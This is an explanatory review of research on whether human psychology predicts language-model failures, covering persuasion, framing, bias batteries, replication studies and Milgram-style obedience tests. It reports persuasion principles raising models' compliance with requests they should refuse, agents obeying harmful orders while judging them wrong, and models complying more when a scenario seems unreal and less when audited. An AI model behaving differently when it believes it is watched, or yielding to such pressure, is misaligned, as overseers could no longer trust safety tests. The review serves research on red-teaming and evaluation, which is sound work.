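# Do models of human psychology predict the failures of language models?

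## What it means for psychology to predict a model's failures

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Around 2023, researchers began testing these models with psychology experiments designed for people. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz were among the first, according to *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023). They found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, showed some of the same cognitive biases as people. A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not affect the answer. Other teams later tested how models respond to persuasion, group pressure and the wording of choices.

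Language models make mistakes, give in to pressure and sometimes help with things they should refuse. The people who look for these failures can test only a tiny part of what users might type. Psychologists have documented many ways that human judgement goes wrong and have theories to explain most of them. Testers need to know whether these theories can also predict how a model will fail.

So far, human psychology has correctly predicted some effects on language models but not others. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven textbook principles of persuasion on three models, using requests for instructions that the models should have withheld. The share of conversations in which a model complied rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, and each principle raised it, as human psychology would lead one to expect. *The Long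 Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the framing effect, in which people tend to play safe when a choice is described in terms of gains and gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. In all seven models tested, the wording shifted the answers the opposite way. That is one test with five scenarios, and not every test agrees. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ge and colleagues in which reasoning models hardly reacted to the wording. Still, a tester who relied only on the textbook could not have known which of the two effects would carry over to models.

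### How developers make a language model

Transfer is the appearance in models of an effect first seen in people. Arguments about transfer mostly depend on how models are trained, which happens in two main stages.

In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, including books, web pages, forum threads and computer code. Researchers call the result a base model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth et al., 2025) compares the way it generates text to rolling dice. For any piece of text, the model makes a die with a possible next word on each side, giving likelier words more sides. It rolls the die, adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model can correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28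 only if it has learned long multiplication. Similarly, it will predict a quarrel between two colleagues better if it keeps track of what each of them wants.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. In post-training, the developer gives it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts its internal numbers until the assistant's replies are more helpful, more accurate and less harmful. People who rate the answers provide part of the guidance. This stage also strengthens the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, so when someone gets a model to comply with a request it had refused, post-training is largely what failed.

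Some models then get further training in working through problems. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case, OpenAI's o1, which learned by trial and reward to break a problem into steps before giving its final answer. Models like this are called reasoning models, while conversational models answer directly. Either kind can serve as an agent, a model that takes actions over several steps, such as searching, opening documents or buying things. A bias can therefore lead an agent to make a bad purchase or delete a file, as well as to write a bad paragraph as a chatbot might.

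### Five levels of prediction

"Psychology predicted this" can mean several things of very different strength. A theory of human behaviour might correctly foretell:

1. existence: what moves people also moves the model;
2. direction: it moves the model the same way;
3. size: it moves the model about as far;
4. conditions: the effect comes and goes in the same circumstances;
5. mechanism: the effect happens for the same reason.

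An invented experiment shows how these can differ. Suppose 40% of people agree to fill in a long questionnaire when a stranger asks, and 70% agree when the stranger has just done them a small favour. The theory is that people feel obliged to repay whoever helped them. The experimenters then put a request to a model, with and without a favour. The version without it is a matched control, a prompt that differs from the test prompt only in the feature under study. Finally, they remove the supposed cause by having someone other than the person asking do the favour.

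| Invented case | People who agree | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| No favour | 40% | 20% |
| Favour from the person asking | 70% | 80% |
| Favour from somebody else | 40% | 80% |

The theory correctly predicts that the effect exists and which direction it goes, but not its size, since people shift by 30 points and the model by 60. It also fails to predict when the effect disappears. With nobody to repay, people go back to saying yes 40% of the time, while the model's rate stays at its raised level. This is also strong evidence against the proposed mechanism, because a sense of debt to the person asking cannot explain a shift that persists when there is no debt. Perhaps any mention of kindness makes the text friendlier, and friendly text tends to continue with a yes.

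A tester using this theory would still have found the weakness, which has some value, but would have chosen the wrong remedy. A safeguard designed to detect users who offer favours would miss every prompt in which the favour comes from someone else, and a risk estimate based on the human figure would be too low by half.

Correctly predicting the direction of an effect is fairly weak evidence by itself, because an effect that can run only two ways will match people half the time by chance. A wrong prediction doesn't mean that the model is safe, either. Kraishan notes that a reviewer who asks whether a model reacts to framing as a person does will answer no and miss that the wording moves the model just as far in the opposite direction.

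Effect sizes are hard to compare. *Call Me A Jerk*, an earlier preprint by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), reported persuasion effects about ten times larger than social science experiments usually find. But a model that already complies 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 points, and one that always refuses may not shift at all. In the same team's pilot on a larger model, about half of the conversations hit such a ceiling or floor. A small effect may therefore reflect how often the model complied to begin with more than how easily it is persuaded.

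### Reasons to expect transfer

The best reason to expect human effects in models is that models learn from human writing, which is full of people who defer to doctors, return favours and stick to what they said last week. Meincke and colleagues explain how this could affect a model that predicts words. If titles and credentials in the training text tend to come shortly before somebody goes along with a request, then a credential in the prompt makes the model more likely to comply, even if it feels no respect.

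Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argue that pretraining leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users then talk. If so, the way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what someone with that character would do. This makes sense of some odd findings. For example, after researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. That result is less baffling if the training examples served as evidence about what sort of character writes such code, rather than only as lessons about code.

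Models make mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, much as a novelist's ignorance may lead a character to say something false. That could well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test from a model's behaviour alone, because human-like errors count as evidence for the theory while strange ones are explained as the model playing its character poorly. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is.

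Post-training might add to the resemblance. Raters prefer polite, cooperative answers, and Meincke and colleagues suspect that training on this preference also teaches models to give in to social pressure. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report evidence that seems to conflict with this idea in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected records of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted what each participant did. Post-training made the predictions worse in all three model families they tested, and the gap widened with newer generations in the family they followed over time. The losses were small, averaging 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models on the usual effect-size scale, where 0.2 already counts as a small difference.

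Both claims can be true. A model may become worse at behaving like a participant in an experiment while becoming more agreeable towards its user. Post-training would then make human effects that work through agreeableness more likely to appear in the model, and weaken others.

### Reasons to doubt it

Human theories often explain an effect by what the person stands to lose. People go along with a group partly because they could lose their place in it by dissenting, and they keep their word partly because others will remember. A model has no body, no fear of exclusion, and no reputation to protect in the way a person does. Lennart Meincke acknowledges this in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*: models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience", yet the social cues worked on most of them. One explanation is that models learn the outward pattern of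 behaviour from text without the fear behind it. That would explain why an effect appears in models and runs in the same direction as in people. It gives much less reason to expect the effect to stop where the fear would stop, so human theories look most likely to be wrong about the conditions under which an effect occurs.

Models also learn under different pressures from people. A child who misjudges others has trouble dealing with them, whereas pretraining penalises a model only for predicting the next word poorly. A model may well acquire the human habits that help with that prediction. It may also acquire helpful habits that have no human counterpart, which a list of human errors would not include.

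A more mundane problem is contamination, which means that the training data already contains the experiment researchers are running, often with its expected result. Hagendorff and colleagues complain that many studies copy their prompts word for word from published psychology, so a model may simply reproduce text from its training data. This can create a false match with people if the model continues the prompt the way the textbook does. It can also hide a bias, because textbooks print the correct answer next to the common wrong one. They mention such leakage as one possible reason why biases that were frequent in earlier models had largely disappeared from the newer models of the time.

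### Four views

Meincke and colleagues, including Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who set out the seven principles of persuasion, call models "parahuman". They mean that models, though they have no consciousness or experience, act in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour, "as if" they felt shame or wanted to fit in. On this view, susceptibility to social pressure is a general property of today's models, and social scientists already know a good deal about where to look for it. Meincke and colleagues are confident that persuasion affects models and in which direction, but less sure of the mechanism. They think the most plausible explanation is training on human text and human feedback, and they say they do not know exactly why persuasion works.

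Schröder and colleagues reject the idea that models simulate human psychology. They argue that models can be relied on to generalise to text worded like their training data, but that similarly worded text can mean very different things. When they reworded moral scenarios in ways that changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter, people's ratings shifted far more than the models' did. They are mainly arguing against using models in place of human participants, but their argument also applies to predicting failures. If models resemble people only on text close to their training data, a theory of human psychology will be least dependable on new material, where testers most need predictions.

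McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that understanding a system should start with the problem it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which live on seeds they have buried, remember locations better than scrub jays, which depend on buried seeds much less. Language models developed to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests written for people tend to reveal only the mistakes that people make. Their analysis covers next-word prediction but, as they acknowledge, leaves out post-training, so it can explain little yet about why a model abandons a refusal.

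Hagendorff and colleagues propose a "machine psychology" that treats models as participants and uses psychology's methods without assuming that its conclusions hold for models. An experimenter first predicts how a model will behave if it has some trait and how it will behave if it doesn't. The main task is then to design controls that rule out other explanations of the expected behaviour. A model that fails to show the behaviour may still have the trait, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get easy sums wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues accept psychological terms where they help explain what a model does, but they put little trust in what models report about themselves, because answers to personality questionnaires change with the prompt. They also recommend new wording and large, varied sets of prompts, because a slight change of phrasing can alter a model's output considerably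 and a result from one well-known story may be specific to that story.

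## Large sets of human experiments repeated on models

The persuasion and framing tests each covered one kind of effect. The persuasion effect carried over to models, but the framing effect was reversed. To find out how often human results carry over in general, several teams have run large collections of human experiments on models.

### How often effects appear, and how large they are

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 154 published experiments with GPT-4 in place of the human participants. The later journal version covers 156 experiments and adds two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments were published in five leading journals over the past decade, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. In each experiment, participants read about an invented situation, often at work, and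 answer questions about it. Li Ning, who led the team, reasoned that people can answer without having lived through the situation, so a model might be able to as well.

The models got slightly different materials than people did. Early on, ChatGPT sometimes had trouble with ideas that people take for granted, or gave identical answers on every run, so the team added explanations and had the models answer as various kinds of people. They then repeated each study's original analysis as closely as they could. An effect counted as replicated if it was in the same direction as the original and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result that large.

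By this standard, the three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. A main effect is the average difference made by one factor, such as whether a manager in the story apologises.

That rate is high, perhaps suspiciously so. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that when researchers repeated studies behind 274 published claims, only 55.1% of the claims held up. The two projects covered different experiments, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But if some published findings were flukes, a model that behaved exactly as people do would fail to reproduce them. A model that agrees with the literature more often than new human data do may be reproducing what psychologists have written, either through contamination or simply by predicting which result sounds plausible.

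The null results are more troubling, because the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where the original experiment had found none in people. For GPT-4 in the 2024 preprint, the rate was 76.0% where people had shown an effect and 71.6% where they had not. These two rates are not quite comparable, since a replication must also be in the same direction as the original effect, and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a significant result from GPT-4 was weak evidence that people would show the same effect. More importantly for testers, they cannot assume that a model will be unaffected by something that has no effect on people.

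The effects were also larger in the models than in the original human experiments. Only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes compatible with its answers, contained the original effect. Li suspects that this is because human answers are noisier, since people get distracted and differ from one another, while a thousand answers from one model vary less.

This matters because psychologists usually measure an effect against the spread of the answers. Suppose an apology raises the average rating of a manager from 5 to 6. If ratings typically lie 2 points from the average, as they might among people, the effect is half a standard deviation. If a model's ratings typically lie only half a point from the average, the same one-point rise is two standard deviations, so the effect looks four times as large. A small spread also makes trivial differences statistically significant,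 which could account for many of the surplus effects. The published human effects are an unreliable baseline too. In the replication project with 274 claims, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones, so models may exaggerate the true human effects even more than the published ones.

The amount of exaggeration differs a good deal between models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw only the headline, and others also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on its accuracy. For every human rating, the researchers gave each model the same headline and label, a short description of the person, and an instruction to produce that person's rating. The labels shifted ratings in the same direction in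 people and in all three models, so all three would pass a test that checked only direction. The size of the effect varied much more. After setting aside the other factors, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings among people, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model from Meta.

In both projects the models played human participants, but someone testing an AI assistant wants to know how the assistant itself responds, which may be different. Cui's team saw a hint of this difference in experiments involving race and gender, where replication rates fell sharply. Even when told to ignore social norms, the models tended to choose the ethically safe answer, which Li attributes to developers' safeguards. If Li is right, human results predict model behavior worst in the areas where post-training has been most deliberate,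 which are also the areas where people who test safeguards do most of their testing.

### When the effects occur

Theories of human psychology usually also predict when an effect should appear. Experimenters test this by varying two factors at once and looking for an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. In the invented example below, passengers rate an airline out of 10 after a delay.

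| Invented case | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| People, airline at fault | 3 | 6 |
| People, bad weather | 5 | 5 |
| Model, airline at fault | 3 | 4.5 |
| Model, bad weather | 5 | 6.5 |

Averaged over the two kinds of delay, an apology raises the rating from 4 to 5.5 in both people and the model, so the main effect matches exactly. But people respond to an apology only when the airline is at fault, while the model responds equally in both cases and so misses the interaction. The model's main effect would agree with a theory that apologies work by repairing blame, but the missing interaction would contradict it.

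In the GPT-4 preprint, 47.0% of 138 interactions replicated. Hoq and Weninger report a range of 46% to 63% for the later work. Interactions are harder to establish in people too, because a difference between two differences is noisier than a single difference. More of the original interactions may therefore have been flukes, which could explain part of the shortfall. Low statistical power in the model experiments probably could not, since the models readily produced significant results elsewhere. More likely, theories of human psychology predict what may affect a model more reliably than they predict when the effect will stop.

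The headline experiment fits this pattern. The label's effect on people depended slightly on their politics, and this dependence accounted for 0.2% of the variation. GPT-5.2 came close to people on the size of the main effect but showed almost none of this dependence. In Gemma and Llama, the dependence was larger than in people, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

Psychologists expect some of people's biases to grow or shrink under cognitive load, which means that something else is occupying their attention. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tests whether models' biases change in the same way when a complex conversation comes before the choice. GPT-4.1 matched the human changes most closely. The newer GPT-5 matched them least, and in one set-up its biases tended to change in the opposite direction from people's. That correlation (−0.77)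 was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. The idea of cognitive load also assumes that attention is limited, and it isn't obvious that a model runs short of attention in the same way.

### The spread of answers

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had better human data to compare with. The journal *Management Science* had organised replications of ten influential experiments on how managers order stock, bid and forecast. Several research groups ran each experiment with people in different regions, and the results agreed with the originals, so Zhang and colleagues could be fairly confident that the effects are real. They used nine of the ten experiments, leaving out one that measured how quickly people moved sliders on a screen.

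In one of the nine experiments, participants order stock before they know how much customers will buy. People tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. In another, people order more when they pay for the stock themselves than when customers finance it, although the financial outcome is the same. Conversational models from several developers did the same tasks as people for the same number of rounds. The models reproduced most of the human results, often matching both their direction and their statistical significance.

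The models' answers were nonetheless distributed differently from people's. Suppose half of the human participants order 5 units and half order 15, while every simulated participant orders 10. The averages are identical, but no simulated participant gave the same answer as any person. Zhang and colleagues measured such gaps with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which the answers in one set would have to change to match the other set. In this example the distance is 5 units. They found sizeable gaps across the experiments, because the models did not reproduce the variety, the extremes and the separate clusters in the human data. Asking the models to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Adjusting how randomly a model picks its next word helped more consistently, and sometimes made a small open model perform as well as a larger commercial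 one.

This may not matter much to someone who wants to know what a model does on average. But testers often look for the one conversation in a thousand that goes badly wrong, and a match between averages doesn't show how often that happens.

### Small changes of wording that reverse the meaning

All these replications reuse published experiments or stay close to them. Schröder and colleagues took 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had agreed almost perfectly with people in earlier work, and wrote a reworded version of each. In one, a man cut off a local elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. The researchers had 374 people rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models the same questions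 ten times each.

The models' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's on the original scenarios (1 is perfect agreement), but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.82. For the prisoners, people's rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35 and GPT-4o-mini's from 3.86 to 3.81. Across all 30 scenarios, people's average rating changed by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 for GPT-3.5.

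One of the four models was CENTAUR, which Marcel Binz and others made by training a version of Llama 3.1 on about 10 million answers that people had given in 160 experiments. They described it as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Its ratings changed by 1.25 points on average, hardly more than the 1.18 of the Llama model it came from, so training on psychology data gave it almost no advantage, at least on this task.

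Some of the same results count in CENTAUR's favour. When the scenarios were reworded, CENTAUR's and Llama's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did, and their new ratings still correlated with people's. Schröder and colleagues also compared how closely the new ratings tracked the old ones, and neither model differed significantly from people after correction for the number of comparisons. A second analysis, of how the new ratings depended on the old ones, did find a difference for both models. Some of the scenarios are also bizarre. In one, a man closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model trained on text with many typing errors might treat such a sentence as a mistake, although the instructions warned that strange words were not mistakes. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer errors of a related kind, such as confusing a word with its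 opposite, and all four models are now old. The result is good evidence against the claim about "any experiment", but much weaker evidence about what current models would do.

Even a version of CENTAUR that matched every human answer in an experiment could arrive at those answers differently than people do. Schröder and colleagues cite an objection by Bowers and others that CENTAUR lacks the limits on human thinking, such as limits on memory, and that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from it.

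### Batteries of biases

Other researchers start from a list of known biases and write new test questions for each. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) covered 30 biases in 20 models, with 30,000 tests set in management decisions. Each test has two versions that match except that one contains the biasing element. In the test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, both versions ask a marketing manager what share of a budget to spend on a campaign. The biasing version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

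The usual score for a pair is k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂), where a₁ is the answer to the control, a₂ is the answer to the biased version, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If people shift upwards, a model that goes from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale scores 2/6, or 0.33, while one that goes from 1 to 3 scores 2/3, or 0.67, although both move two points. The score is therefore better at showing the direction of a shift than its size.

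Most of the biases ran in the human direction, with framing averaging 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Two ran strongly the other way. People tend to stick with existing arrangements and hold on to investments that have lost money, whereas the models leaned towards change in both cases. A theory that correctly predicts most of 30 directions is useful, but a tester can't tell from the average which two will be reversed. The direction can also depend on the sample. Kraishan took the scenarios for a later six-bias test from the same benchmark and found framing reversed.

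Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picks answers at random. Its average bias was zero because its shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But when they ignored direction and averaged the size of the shifts, the program scored 0.54, while the real models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. A ranking of models by this "absolute" bias therefore reflects inconsistent answers as well as bias.

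Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight biases in 45 models and collected more than 2.8 million responses. They report average rates of bias-consistent behaviour from 17.8% for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to 57.3% for the worst, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each model's rate also varied widely between biases. Gemma 2 9B gave the biased answer in about 43% of cases overall, but in 84% of the framing questions and only 1% of those on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

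The count also has no matched control. It records how often a model picks the answer a biased person would pick, and a model guessing between two answers will do that half the time. The worst score may therefore reflect incompetence more than bias. In some questions the "biased" answer is also defensible. In one, an electrician and a therapist are described by their clothes, one wearing overalls and boots and the other a dress shirt, and the model must pick out the therapist. Choosing the person in the dress shirt counts as bias, but clothes are some evidence of a person's job. Models looked most biased on a few types of question, and this type, about judging by resemblance, was among them.

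The comparisons within the study are more informative than the totals, because they show that giving a model more context can reduce one bias and worsen another. When Knipper and colleagues added detail and clearer instructions to the prompts, the share of answers showing availability bias (judging risks by how easily examples come to mind) fell from 28% to 13%. But the share showing overattribution (explaining behaviour by character and ignoring circumstances) rose from 33% to 48% by the third of five levels of detail.

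A model's biases can also depend on the language it is tested in. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a human control group in English, Hebrew and Russian. Something like confirmation bias appeared only in ChatGPT's Russian answers. In every other combination of model and language, the models were more accurate on that task than the people.

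### Wording and chance

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect one answer per prompt will mistake some of the chance variation between a model's answers for an effect of the prompt's wording.

*BiAxisBias* (2026) measured the problem by asking models whether they agreed with various statements, using several phrasings with the same meaning. Across three phrasings, the answer changed at least once for 10.5% of the 320 combinations of model and statement. When the question was asked three times in identical words, the answer still changed for 6.25%. Wording therefore had an effect of its own, but chance alone could produce more than half of the apparent instability. An experimenter who runs one control prompt and one biased prompt, once each, cannot separate the bias from the effects of wording and chance.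 Separating them requires using several phrasings of each prompt and running each phrasing repeatedly.

These results, taken together with those from the moral scenarios, are hard to reconcile with any theory based on how people read. Some models changed their answers when only the wording changed, and others kept their answers when a one-letter change reversed the meaning.

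## Whether models recognise the famous experiments

Repeating a test in several phrasings can show that an effect is real, but not why it occurs. The cause is especially hard to find when the experiment is famous, because the model's training data almost certainly included it.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant has the easy task of saying which of three lines is as long as a reference line. Several other people, all secretly working with the experimenter, first give the same wrong answer aloud, and participants go along with them about a third of the time. If a model does the same, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, sees three possible explanations. The model may have a general tendency to give way to a majority, in which case it would do so in ordinary use too. It may be recalling the published finding, because text like the prompt usually comes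 with that result. Or it may be acting out what a subject in that experiment is supposed to do, much as a volunteer who has guessed the purpose of a study may try to produce the expected result.

Testers can try to tell recall, acting out and a standing disposition apart by changing the prompt. Recall should fade when unfamiliar content replaces the famous lines, and acting out should stop when nothing in the prompt suggests an experiment. A standing disposition should persist through both changes. Schröder and colleagues saw something like this fading when they reworded moral scenarios. The models also differed widely from one another on the reworded scenarios, as one would expect if their earlier match with people came partly from recall.

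### Simulated obedience

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would go in obeying an order to hurt someone. Forty men came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of learning. An experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in another room a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that all 40 men went up to at least 300 volts, and 26 went on to the maximum of 450. Forecasters had expected people to generally stop by 240 volts. So a model that matches the human pattern either captures something about people that those forecasters missed or was trained on accounts of the result.

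*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) was an early attempt to simulate Milgram's obedience study, using a version of GPT-3. The model continued a written record about a participant, such as a Ms. Wagner, rather than taking the teacher's place itself. At each of 30 shock levels, a program added the latest events to the record, and the model wrote what Ms. Wagner did next. The program then used a second query to the model to classify whether she had given the shock, and added the experimenter's scripted response.

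Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 65% of Milgram's 40 men. With so few people in the original, the ten-point gap could easily be chance. Disobedience in the simulation also jumped at 300 volts, when the learner starts pounding on the wall.

Aher and colleagues assumed that the model had almost certainly seen descriptions of Milgram's study, so they wrote a new scenario about harmful obedience with a similar structure but different details. This guards against a model that repeats a memorised passage. It is less useful against a model that has learned the general lesson that ordinary people obey harmful orders, since it could apply that lesson to any story with an authority and a victim.

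Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, ran the same set-up on three later models. They argue that leaked data does little harm because the prompts ask how "The Teacher" would behave, not what is right. This isn't very convincing, because "The Teacher", "The Learner" and "The Experimenter" are the roles in Milgram's study, so the names identify the source.

In Zakazov and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 closely followed the human pattern, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B began to withdraw earlier. The results were more informative when the researchers described the teacher as very agreeable or very disagreeable. In a human version of the experiment, more agreeable people had given stronger shocks, perhaps because they found it harder to defy the experimenter. In all three models, agreeable teachers withdrew sooner, and every very agreeable GPT-4o teacher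 had stopped before 315 volts. Zakazov and colleagues suspect that the models treated "agreeable" as a sign of a good person. DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the famous result but reversed a little-known finding about the same experiment. Either recall or a rough stereotype of how people behave would produce that combination, but a faithful simulation of people would not.

More recent studies make the model itself the teacher. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested 11 open models with 12 numbered shock buttons and scripted messages from the experimenter and learner. Over 2,640 runs, most models reached the last button or came close to it even while writing that they were distressed, as Milgram's participants also protested and carried on.

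Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a simpler mechanism explains the likeness. A model continues patterns in text, and a transcript of it pressing one button after another is a strong pattern. Consistent with this, models were more likely to carry on when the program deleted their comments from the transcript and left only the record of presses and refusals. The study varied whether the comments stayed, whether the experimenter's final demand included a threat to shut the model down, and whether the program faked half of the presses. But every version had an experimenter, so the study can't show how much of the compliance came from authority.

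Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a similar test of agents in Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The agents ran on models including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. In 79% of 80 runs, the agents continued to 450 volts. Afterwards, they rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones, and Ben-Zion concludes that they understood the act was wrong and obeyed anyway.

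Another possible explanation is that the agents worked out that the experiment was a simulation, although the researchers did not tell them. The scenario was Milgram's own, and a model that recognised it would probably also have learned that nobody got hurt. When an agent refused, saying it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which made the run more like Aher's simulation.

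Signs of a test can make a model more or less likely to comply. Bose summarises studies in which reasoning models refused more when they seemed to be under audit and complied more when the situation seemed hypothetical. Models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. A typed story about a shock machine looks hypothetical, so agents might well obey less often with real equipment. A safety check that looks like an audit, however, could make a model seem safer than it is.

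Pihlakas and Dagohoy found a weakness that would matter even if every model had recognised the experiment. Each reply had to begin with a set word for pressing or refusing. Refusals often broke this format, for instance when a model objected in ordinary prose. The program then discarded the reply as invalid and prompted the model again, and the model sometimes pressed the button on the next attempt. No theory of obedience would lead a researcher to look for this, because an experimenter doesn't discard a human teacher's refusal for being badly phrased.

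### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Bose built PsyAgentBench to separate the three explanations. In the named version of each experiment, the instructions tell the model that it is taking part in, say, a replication of Asch's study. The unnamed version presents the same task as routine work. Each experiment also runs with both textbook content and invented content of the same structure. For example, strings of symbols replace Asch's lines, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak in a well-known dilemma. The model is given either no personality or a one-sentence description of one of two personalities. One is warm and cooperative, and the other is sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Bose released 41,904 trials from seven experiments, although two of the seven did not work as tests.

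The table covers four of the other five. It shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no personality added. Zero means no effect, and 1 means roughly the largest possible effect.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
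| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

**Conformity.** gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the instructions did not name the experiment, but followed it in 83.3% of the textbook trials when they did. It had judged the lines correctly, since it gave the correct length in its reply, then overrode it and explained that it was going along with the group. It conformed more than twice as often as humans, who did so about a third of the time, while a model repeating the published figure would have matched the human rate. Acting out the experiment explains these results better than recalling the published figure or having a standing disposition to conform.

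Recall is more clearly visible in Llama 3.3 70B. With no personality, it almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. With both the name and the cooperative personality, it conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of trials with symbol strings. A tester who had run only the textbook version would have reported a successful replication of Asch. In the same comparison, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. These results come from an easy task, and models may still follow a majority on harder questions.

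**Anchoring.** The name made almost no difference. gpt-oss-120B gave its usual answer to general-knowledge questions despite the irrelevant number, but more or less repeated the number when asked about invented quantities. If it were recalling the textbook finding, it should have anchored most on the general-knowledge questions, which are the textbook ones.

Nearly total anchoring looks like an extreme bias, but Bose points out that it may be rational. Suppose a sensible estimator combines what it already believes with the number in the prompt:

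answer = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w on the anchor should be larger when the estimator knows less. For the boiling point of water, w should be close to 0. For the price of a made-up mineral, the anchor is the only number available, so w should be close to 1. The model's answers fit both cases. By contrast, an anchor pulls people's estimates part of the way towards it even when they know something about the answer.

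The results do not support Bose's conclusion that the model lacks this middle ground, because the questions concerned either things the model knew or things nobody could know. Bose has yet to test the model on questions where it has partial knowledge. The rational reading also requires the anchor to look like a clue. If the prompt made clear that the number came from a lottery draw, repeating it would be a mistake however little the model knew.

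**Framing.** When the instructions didn't name the experiment, the model chose the safe option nearly every time, whether the prompt described gains or losses. Once they named it, the model chose the safe option in 99.4% of the textbook trials about gains and 37.5% of those about losses. The effect was even larger with invented content, which suggests the model wasn't just recalling the textbook figures. It may have learned that a framing experiment should show a difference between gains and losses and produced one, or it may have reacted to being tested. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result gives no sign that this model has a standing tendency to respond to framing, though the models in Kraishan's test did react to the wording.

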